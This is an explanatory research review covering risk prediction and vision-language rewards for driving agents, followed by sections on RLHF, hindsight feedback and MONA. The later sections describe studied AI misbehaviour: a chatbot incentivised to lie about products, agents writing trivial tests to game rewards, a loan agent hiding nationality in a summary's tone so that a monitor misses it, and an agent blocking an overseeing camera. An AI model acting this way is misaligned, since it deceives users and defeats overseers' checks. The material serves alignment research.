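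*RiskWorld* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports another case where a simple rule competes well with a learned model. The model predicts three seconds ahead to identify which road user or obstacle will become dangerous. On recorded collision scenarios from CARLA, it found 40% of the dangerous objects, while a rule that flagged everything within 10 metres found 62%. The rule's false-alarm rate in uneventful scenes was 15%, against 2% for the model, so the model had the better overall score. But an agent that must not miss a hazard might do better with the rule.

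### Comparing several futures for each plan

Qu and colleagues predict one path for each surrounding vehicle, without reporting the prediction's uncertainty. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates each plan in several possible futures. An existing planner, DrivoR, proposes 64 paths. For each path, the system predicts four ways events might unfold and scores the result. These predictions are compact lists of numbers that summarise the scene, not images.

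From these branches, a network estimates ten quantiles of the outcome. The final score combines their mean, the average of the worst fifth (the CVaR) and the spread between branches:

score = mean − 0.5 × (mean − CVaR) − 0.1 × standard deviation

Suppose one plan has a mean outcome of 84, but the worst fifth of its outcomes average 40 and its standard deviation is 20. Its score is 84 − 22 − 2 = 60. A steadier plan with a mean of 80, a worst-fifth average of 74 and a standard deviation of 4 scores 76.6, so the system chooses it despite the lower mean.

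Zhao and colleagues kept DrivoR's cameras, vision network and proposed paths the same, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. The three benchmarks they used differ in how much the planner's choices affect what happens next.

| Benchmark | What happens after the planner chooses | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | Other road users repeat their recorded movements | 93.1 | 94.2 |
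| NAVSIM, second version | The planner drives again from prepared follow-up scenes | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| HUGSIM | The planner keeps driving in a reconstructed 3D scene | 35.7 | 39.5 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from HUGSIM, the only closed-loop test of the three. The gain there was largest in the most difficult scenarios, where the score rose from 32.5 to 39.2. The 1.1-point gain on the first version of NAVSIM is no larger than the difference the benchmark's designers found between training runs of another planner with different random seeds.

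Ranking plans by risk explains only part of these gains. When Zhao and colleagues added the components one at a time, this ranking came last and raised the score by 0.3 points on the first version of NAVSIM and 0.7 on the second. Predicting the consequences of each path step by step raised it more, by 0.6 and 1.7 points.

Four branches also provide little information about rare disasters. If the branches were random samples, a crash with a 1% chance would be missing from all four in 96% of cases. The network could learn to reserve a branch for unlikely dangers, but only if its training data included them. Zhao and colleagues assume they have a target score for each path in each branch, but a recording shows only one future. The other targets have to come from a simulator or another model, and they will contain any errors it makes.

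Choosing the highest-scoring of many plans makes scoring errors more likely to affect the result. If a scoring system had a 2% chance of badly overrating any given plan, and its errors were independent, it would badly overrate at least one of 64 plans 73% of the time. That plan would have a good chance of ranking first. Considering more plans therefore helps only if the scores are reliable enough to identify the right one.

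### The time it takes to predict

A detailed prediction can take longer to generate than the predicted danger takes to arrive. The video model trained on accident footage takes about 23 seconds to generate a single clip on one graphics processor, and the agent needs a separate clip for every action it considers. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers almost 580 metres in the time it takes to generate one clip. The researchers say this delay rules out closed-loop use on a real vehicle for now.

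Qu and colleagues' agent takes about 0.25 seconds per decision, during which a car at the same speed travels 6 metres. It saves time by predicting the movements of up to nine vehicles instead of a whole video. But the simulator gives it the exact positions of those vehicles, so the figure doesn't include the time a real car would need to find them with its sensors.

Thomas and colleagues designed SMBPO to use its world model only in training, partly because planning with a model at every step can be too slow to control a robot in real time. The trained policy can act immediately, but it doesn't check its actions against predicted futures. If it meets a hazard that its training rollouts never included, it has to rely on what it learned from other situations.

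## Using vision-language models to recognise developing hazards

Some warnings of danger are hard to express as a number. When a ball rolls into the road 20 metres ahead, its distance and time-to-collision (TTC) are poor measures of the risk. The danger is a child who may run after it, and the child isn't in any of the measurements yet. A parked car whose driver is about to open the door has the same position and speed as an empty one. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping off it. Both can be almost the same distance from the car, but they call for different responses.

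Designers cannot write a rule for every hazard, as they might for balls or doors. Vision-language models learn from very large collections of images and text, so they may already associate a ball in the road with a child. Researchers have used these models to score scenes during training and included the score in the agent's reward.

### Comparing a scene with a sentence

The simplest method uses CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with captions. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its training pulls the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The reward then depends on the cosine similarity between the embedding of the scene, u, and that of a sentence, w:

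sim(u, w) = u · w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

This is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The choice of sentence matters. *VLM-RL* (2024) points out that "safe driving" covers a wide range of situations, so the phrase doesn't match any particular picture. An earlier method, LORD, describes only what to avoid, which gives the agent little guidance on what to do instead. *VLM-RL* therefore uses one good and one bad description:

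R = ½ sim(scene, good) − ½ sim(scene, bad)

DriveVLM-RL scores a scene by its similarity to two descriptions, "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road". If the similarities are 0.26 and 0.20 respectively, the score is 0.03. *CLIP-RLDrive* (2024) instead matches each scene at a junction without traffic lights to an instruction, and rewards the agent if its action follows that instruction.

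Similarity scores can be badly wrong. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested them in three game-like environments. Scores stayed high when the researchers negated an instruction or swapped the order of two steps. Agents exploited the scores by repeating easy actions, such as moving in one direction, and often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. Rewarding the wrong behaviour did more damage than failing to reward the right behaviour.

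That is a reason to be wary of a description like "no car accidents". If CLIP gives little weight to the word "no", the good description becomes more like the bad one. The game experiments used models adapted to game footage, so the problem may be smaller or larger in driving.

### When the slower model runs

DriveVLM-RL scores each scene through two pathways. The static pathway uses CLIP to compare an overhead map of the scene with the two fixed sentences. The dynamic pathway uses a larger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, but only when a fast object detector finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal in the front camera's image. In four sample drives, this happened in 11–66% of frames.

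Qwen3-VL then uses the last few camera frames to select one of ten descriptions, such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". This description replaces the bad sentence in the formula, and CLIP compares the camera image with it.

The two scores set a target speed:

v_target = v_max × (R_static + R_dynamic + 0.1) / 0.3

The system limits the target speed to between 0 and v_max. With a maximum of 35 km/h and a static score of 0.03, the target is about 15 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out and the dynamic score is −0.04, the target falls to 10.5 km/h. The agent's reward is highest when it drives at the target speed, in the centre of its lane and without swerving. A collision brings a large penalty.

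Running Qwen3-VL on every frame lowered the agent's success rate from 57% to 30% and raised its collisions from 0.2 to 0.5 per test drive. The researchers attribute this to false alarms on clear roads, such as "A vehicle might suddenly appear", and to the extra processing, which delayed the rewards so that the agent learned from outdated ones. The experiment was a single training run and doesn't separate these causes. The false alarms also illustrate a difficulty with hidden hazards, because the agent sometimes needs a warning that something might appear.

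The delay affects only training, because the finished agent uses neither CLIP nor Qwen3-VL, whereas *Jev with Foresight* consults a language model every half second while driving. However, the DriveVLM-RL agent has to recognise danger from its own inputs, which are the overhead map, its speed and controls, and the route ahead. It doesn't receive the camera images used to calculate its reward. If the map doesn't show car doors, for example, then even if an opening door were scored perfectly, the agent could at best learn to be careful near every parked car.

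DriveVLM-RL wouldn't give that score anyway. Neither a ball nor a car door triggers the slower model, although an elephant does. Almost all of the ten descriptions refer to something already on the road. The system can distinguish a crossing pedestrian from a clear road, but it has no description for a pedestrian who is about to cross.

### Test results for DriveVLM-RL

Huang, Sheng and colleagues compared the system with 11 other rewards in a CARLA town with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. They trained three agents per reward and tested each on ten routes. The table shows five of the results.

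| Reward | Success | Collisions per drive | Speed at impact | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned sum of terms (Chen-SAC) | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 km/h | 24.3 km/h |
| Code written by a language model (Revolve) | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 km/h | 17.4 km/h |
| Description of danger only (LORD) | 0% | 0.07 | 1.5 km/h | 0.4 km/h |
| Two fixed descriptions (VLM-RL) | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h | 14.4 km/h |
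| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 km/h | 14.5 km/h |

LORD's agent rarely crashed because it barely moved. A scene without a collision scores well even if the car is standing still.

The success rates correspond to 17 of 30 drives for DriveVLM-RL, 15 for the hand-tuned reward and 12 for VLM-RL, and differences this small could be due to chance. DriveVLM-RL also collided twice as often as VLM-RL, though at a lower average speed (1.8 km/h). Even that average is uncertain, because its standard deviation across the three agents was 3.0 km/h, which is possible only if two agents averaged almost 0 and the third about 5. In training, DriveVLM-RL had collisions in fewer episodes than VLM-RL, but slightly more collisions per kilometre (1.6 against 1.5).

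To test whether the descriptions could replace the collision penalty, the researchers removed the penalty and let episodes continue after the agent hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. DriveVLM-RL averaged 476 such collisions during training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL. That suggests the agent learns some caution from the dynamic score, but 27% of its most recent episodes still included at least one of these collisions.

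In four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL succeeded on only 6% of drives, compared with 14% under a hand-designed reward for smooth driving, but it had the lowest impact speed in every town.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, moved the trained agents to a full-sized van. Without a simulator to supply a perfect overhead map, they built a map from the van's front camera. In simulation, switching to a camera-based map and a new control system cut DriveVLM-RL's success rate from 57% to 27%. The map showed the road fairly well, but the areas it marked as vehicles or pedestrians barely overlapped their true positions.

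The van did better in simple trials at up to 15 km/h. At a stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 of 20 trials with DriveVLM-RL and 16 of 20 with VLM-RL. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the trials took place at one site on one day. None of the ten descriptions mentions a stop sign, so the agent may have been responding to something else, such as pedestrians near the crossing.

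### Rewarding the predicted next scene

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a small vision-language model to write new descriptions instead of choosing them from a list. The model runs when the embedding of the current scene is far from those of all recent scenes. If a car ahead brakes without warning, the "present" description might be "Car ahead brakes suddenly, risking crash" and the "ideal" one "Brake smoothly to keep safe distance".

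A vision-language model can describe hazards that no designer listed. However, the trigger for new descriptions suits sudden changes better than gradual ones, and Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss slowly evolving hazards. Writing a description also takes about three seconds, so if the simulation continues at 25 steps per second, the reward relies on the old descriptions for about 75 steps.

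DriveMind also trains a small world model to predict the embedding of the next scene. Besides terms for the task and for speed, lane position, heading and stability, the reward includes

½ sim(now, ideal) − ½ sim(now, present) + 0.05 sim(predicted next, ideal)

The last term rewards an action if the predicted next scene resembles the ideal description. The prediction covers only one step. At 25 steps per second and DriveMind's average speed of 19 km/h, the car travels about 20 centimetres per step.

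The foresight term also adds little to what the agent already maximises. The return includes the next step's reward, which gives the similarity between the next scene and the ideal description a weight of about ½. The foresight term raises that weight by roughly a tenth. Any foresight beyond the next step has to come from the value function.

The researchers removed one part of the reward at a time and tested the results in CARLA:

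| Version | Success | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full DriveMind | 97% | 19.4 km/h |
| No foresight term | 87% | 19.2 km/h |
| No comparison with descriptions | 67% | 17.6 km/h |
| No terms for speed, lane position, heading and stability | 0% | 0.6 km/h |

The descriptions made a clear difference. The effect of foresight is less certain, because the two success rates would differ by only 3 drives in 30 if each of the three agents drove ten routes. The last row shows another agent that hardly moves when its reward depends mostly on how the scene looks.

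*DriveVLM-RL* reports a similar failure when its agent was rewarded with the similarity scores alone, and attributes it to the agent standing almost still. But that agent averaged 14.0 km/h, nearly as fast as the full system, so this explanation doesn't fit the results.

DriveMind's 97% success rate and DriveVLM-RL's 57% come from different tests, so they aren't comparable. A third method, VLM-RL, succeeded on 93% of drives in DriveMind's tests, where the other traffic was all cars, but on 40% in DriveVLM-RL's tests, which included pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

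### Inferring hazards that are not yet visible

Neither system is built to infer a hazard from its effect on other road users, such as a driver braking for an obstacle only that driver can see. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Liu, Yan and colleagues train vision-language models to do this. Their method, PR-Reasoner, gives the model five camera frames covering two seconds. The model describes the scene, identifies a visible warning sign, infers the hidden risk and recommends an action. In one example, it takes a car's brake lights on a motorway as a sign of a hidden obstacle and advises slowing down.

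The researchers collected 523 driving clips and marked when the warning sign appeared, when the hazard itself became visible, and when the collision or near-collision occurred. The median time between the warning sign and the visible hazard was 1.63 seconds. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 41 metres in that time, slightly more than the 39 metres it needs to stop once it brakes.

A model that runs while the car is driving would use up most or all of this extra time. The two versions the researchers timed took 1.5 and 2.4 seconds to answer, so the slower one would typically respond after the hazard had come into view. This delay would matter much less if the model only scored recorded experience during training, as in DriveVLM-RL.

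Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. For the largest Qwen model tested, training had these effects:

| What the grade measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hidden risk | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Avoiding unsupported claims of risk | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Recommending a suitable action | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The model became much better at recommending actions but hardly better at identifying the danger, possibly because every clip contains a real hazard, so "slow down" is often good advice even if the model has misunderstood the scene. The low score for avoiding unsupported claims suggests that false alarms would be common, but the clips don't show how often the model would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. In 81% of the poor answers the researchers examined, the model was wrong about which road user was involved, where it was or what it was doing.

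Recognising a hazard is also different from learning to act on it. Liu and colleagues fed the model's internal representation of the scene into a small path planner, which raised the planner's *NAVSIM* driving score from 67.1 to 71.1 out of 100. That test replays recorded traffic, and they leave closed-loop driving to future work.

To use such a model in reinforcement learning, a designer would have to turn its warning into a reward that falls when the agent drives too fast after the brake lights come on. The agent's observations would also need to include the brake lights, not just positions and speeds.

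## Far-sighted rewards for agents that optimise one step at a time

If a driving reward fell as soon as brake lights came on ahead, even an agent that maximised only its next reward could learn to slow down, because the reward would already account for what might happen later. The usual alternative is to have the agent maximise the sum of its rewards over a long horizon. The choice matters for safety when training language models, because an agent that plans over many steps can also plan to game its reward.

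### Replies that please now and harm later

Companies train chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies and pick the better one, and the chatbot learns to produce replies like those they picked. People usually judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. For example, a shopper may be delighted to hear that a television has an 8K screen, then discover when it arrives that it doesn't.

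*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the rater's forecast. The value of advice depends on what happens after the user follows it, so a rater who judges immediately has to predict the outcome. That prediction relies on what the chatbot has just said, and the chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making the rater too optimistic.

Their scoring system shows how large this incentive can be. A purchase that meets the shopper's requirement at the lowest price scores 1, one that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Suppose the shopper wants an 8K screen and no television in the shop has one. If the chatbot claims one does and the shopper is 90% convinced, the shopper expects the purchase to score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0, so an immediate rating favours the lie, even though the purchase scores −1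 once the television arrives.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and the rater judges the conversation only after a world model has simulated the outcome. The simulation may contain mistakes, but its forecast of how a product turns out doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by misrepresenting the product.

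Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants, using a larger one as the shopper, the rater and the world model. Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and hindsight ratings, but the true score rose only with hindsight ratings and fell below zero with immediate ones. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained assistants.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
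|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so more ratings of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the problem. Training on hindsight ratings also helped outside shopping. On a benchmark's tests for made-up facts, the model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

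The simulation's task was easy, though, because it mainly had to establish whether a product had the requested feature, which a table of product details already recorded. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect. Hindsight feedback also excludes anything that happens after the simulation ends. If it ends on delivery day, for example, a television that fails a year later still looks like a good purchase.

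### Rewards that look several turns ahead

A model can also give an unhelpful reply by ignoring the rest of the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The model can write the program at once, guessing at details the user never mentioned, or ask about those details first. A rating of immediate helpfulness favours the first reply, even though its program is wrong.

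CollabLLM scores each reply by the conversations it leads to:

reward for a reply = E[R(conversation so far + reply + simulated future turns)]

R = task success − min(λ · length, 1) + engagement

A language model plays the user, and the simulation runs for up to a fixed number of turns. Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference answer. The length term discourages long conversations. Another language model scores engagement. In the example, this reward strongly favoured the clarifying question, especially when the simulation covered two or three further turns.

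The table compares the original language model, the same model with an instruction to ask questions, and one of the versions trained with the new reward.

| Model | Similarity to target document (0–100) | Programs that passed their tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

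To test whether these gains came from looking ahead or just from the extra training, Wu and colleagues also trained versions on immediate rewards, using the document task. Versions that looked one to three turns ahead generally produced better documents in shorter conversations. In a separate study with 201 people, CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%.

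The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a different set of questions, it answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%, though it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

In some versions of CollabLLM, the model being trained also writes its own later replies in the simulated conversation, so one reply can earn reward by setting up another. A clarifying question is a harmless example, and the fixed reference answers make it harder to earn reward through harmful setups. Many real tasks have no such answers, so an agent that prepares for its own future rewards has more opportunities to cheat.

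### Planning to game the reward

Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of cheating multi-step reward hacking. The agent follows a strategy its designers wouldn't want, and at least two of its steps are needed together to earn the high return. Each step may look acceptable on its own, which makes the strategy hard for an overseer to detect.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what the agent maximises. An ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest expected return:

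r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A MONA agent replaces the later rewards with A, an overseer's approval of the action's long-term usefulness, and maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The overseer can be a person or another model. The agent can still learn to prepare for the distant future, but only in ways that the overseer expects will help.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness, but this grade had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing them. Suppose that thorough tests get a grade of 0.9 and lead to a program that passes 70% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the program passes them all. Without discounting, an ordinary agent that writes trivial tests instead of thorough ones loses 0.01 points in the first step and gains 0.3 in the second. A MONA agent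 choosing its tests considers only the loss of 0.01, so it prefers the thorough ones.

When asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, the ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both kinds of agent were graded the same way, so the difference came from whether the second step's reward affected the first step.

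The second experiment involved hidden communication. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

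The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances favourably for Welsh applicants and unfavourably for English ones, and then to act on the tone of its description. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

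In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera is supposed to end the episode after the first box, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original training data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

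MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalising long programs.

The first step also depends on the grader. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why the agent doesn't write trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner replied that the grader probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers didn't try a grader that scored trivial and thorough tests equally, but under MONA it would have given the agent no reason to prefer either.

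### Where the approval comes from

MONA loses its protection if the overseer bases approval on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by passing each summary to a separate model that was no longer being trained, and using the result of that model's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the other model to use nationality, so it was again cheating over two steps even though it still optimised only one.

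This result conflicts with the reasoning behind RLHS. Liang and colleagues distrust a rater's forecast because the chatbot can influence it, but Farquhar and colleagues distrust outcomes for the same reason. Each concern applies to a different kind of cheating. Hindsight exposes a false claim about a television, because the simulated delivery contradicts it, but not a biased loan decision if the outcome measure rewards the bias. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it would be safer to use forecasts and address single-step deception by other means, such as giving human raters better tools.

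People can't judge every action, so a learned model would probably have to supply the approval. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox by training one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, then using the difference between their estimates as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might have improved the agent's performance or brought the cheating back.

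### Good plans the overseer can't recognise

A MONA agent gives up plans whose value the overseer can't see. The standard example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made the move difficult or impossible to learn, since an overseer wouldn't have approved of it.

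Filan doubts that this example shows a large loss of performance, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and recognising a good move is easier than finding one. He suggests measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

Theory gives some reason to expect an improvement. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the expected return from letting an expert take over after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. The agent picks the best next action according to the expert's own estimates, whereas an imitator would repeat the expert's choice. If the approval came from an optimal policy, the agent would also be optimal.

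Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. The agent then maximises

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵐrₜ₊ₘ + A

where A is the approval at the step after the last reward. This resembles an n-step return, except that the overseer's judgement replaces the agent's own value estimate. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent do the task when the approval was unreliable, but it also made cheating more likely. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, the horizon could be longer before cheating appeared. A designer wouldn't usually know how many steps the easiest form of cheating takes, so the safe horizon is hard to calculate.

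In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought developers could usually detect and correct cheating by those systems. They intended MONA for more capable systems and for cases where even rare, hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Myopic training can produce a far-sighted model

Optimising one step at a time limits what training rewards, but the resulting model may still plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they learn by predicting the next piece of text. A model that learns to imitate people may also imitate their long-term plans. Developers can strengthen this tendency by training several models and keeping the one that does best on long tasks, which selects for foresight that the training objective never rewarded.

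Training a model on approval can teach it to plan. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that if overseers approve of actions by imagining where they lead, a model can earn high approval by predicting the same outcomes and choosing actions that produce them. For example, if a programmer rates each new feature of an app by how many users it should attract, a model could learn to forecast user numbers and plan to increase them, even though each rating covers a single feature.

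This isn't necessarily harmful, since a useful agent has to learn something about consequences. It becomes dangerous when the overseer correctly predicts an attractive result but misses the objectionable way the agent will achieve it. In the interview with Filan, Lindner accepted that such a policy could earn the highest possible approval, but said that training is unlikely to find it because its early steps would usually look strange to the overseer and so earn less approval than an ordinary plan.

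That reply is plausible when a person judges each step, but weaker when the approval comes from a very good forecaster. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating, not that the finished model will never cheat.

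### An overseer who must foresee the crash

The argument for MONA is weaker in driving because a collision is easy to detect and nearly always bad. A long horizon lets the agent learn from collisions that nobody predicted, whereas a one-step horizon requires the overseer to anticipate collisions.

In the earlier motorway example, a one-step agent gives up only 0.03 points by braking hard, so an approval reward slightly larger than that would make it brake. But the overseer has to approve of braking while the van ahead is still moving normally, which requires either seeing the queue or knowing that the gap would be too short if the van stopped dead.

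An overseer can take longer to judge an action than the agent takes to choose it, because approval only has to be ready in time for training. A person can study a recording, or a slow model can analyse it. The learned risk forecasts described earlier could also provide approval, but if they were trained on data with few crashes, they may miss the same hazards as the agent. Basing approval on an expert driver's expected return doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to estimate how often that driver's choices lead to a crash.

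Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the longest step that an overseer can judge accurately. A person can judge whether a whole overtaking manoeuvre was wise, but can hardly do so for a tenth of a second of steering. However, a longer step also gives the agent more opportunity to cheat within it.

Driving agents sometimes exploit their rewards over several steps. Sisask and colleagues trained an agent that avoided red-light penalties by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. An overseer would probably have disapproved as soon as the car left its lane, even without having foreseen the trick. Heath suggests that an agent rewarded for passing a safety test might similarly learn to seek out situations it handles well and avoid those where it would fail. Heath also considers approval for complex driving scenes a hard problem in itself.

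An intermediate horizon may suit driving better than a single step. An agent that maximises its total reward over the four seconds after each action can learn to brake for a stationary lorry from collisions alone. The overseer's approval would then cover dangers that rarely lead to a crash, such as passing a parked van too fast to stop for someone behind it. An overseer who understands the danger can mark down every such pass, whether or not a pedestrian steps out.
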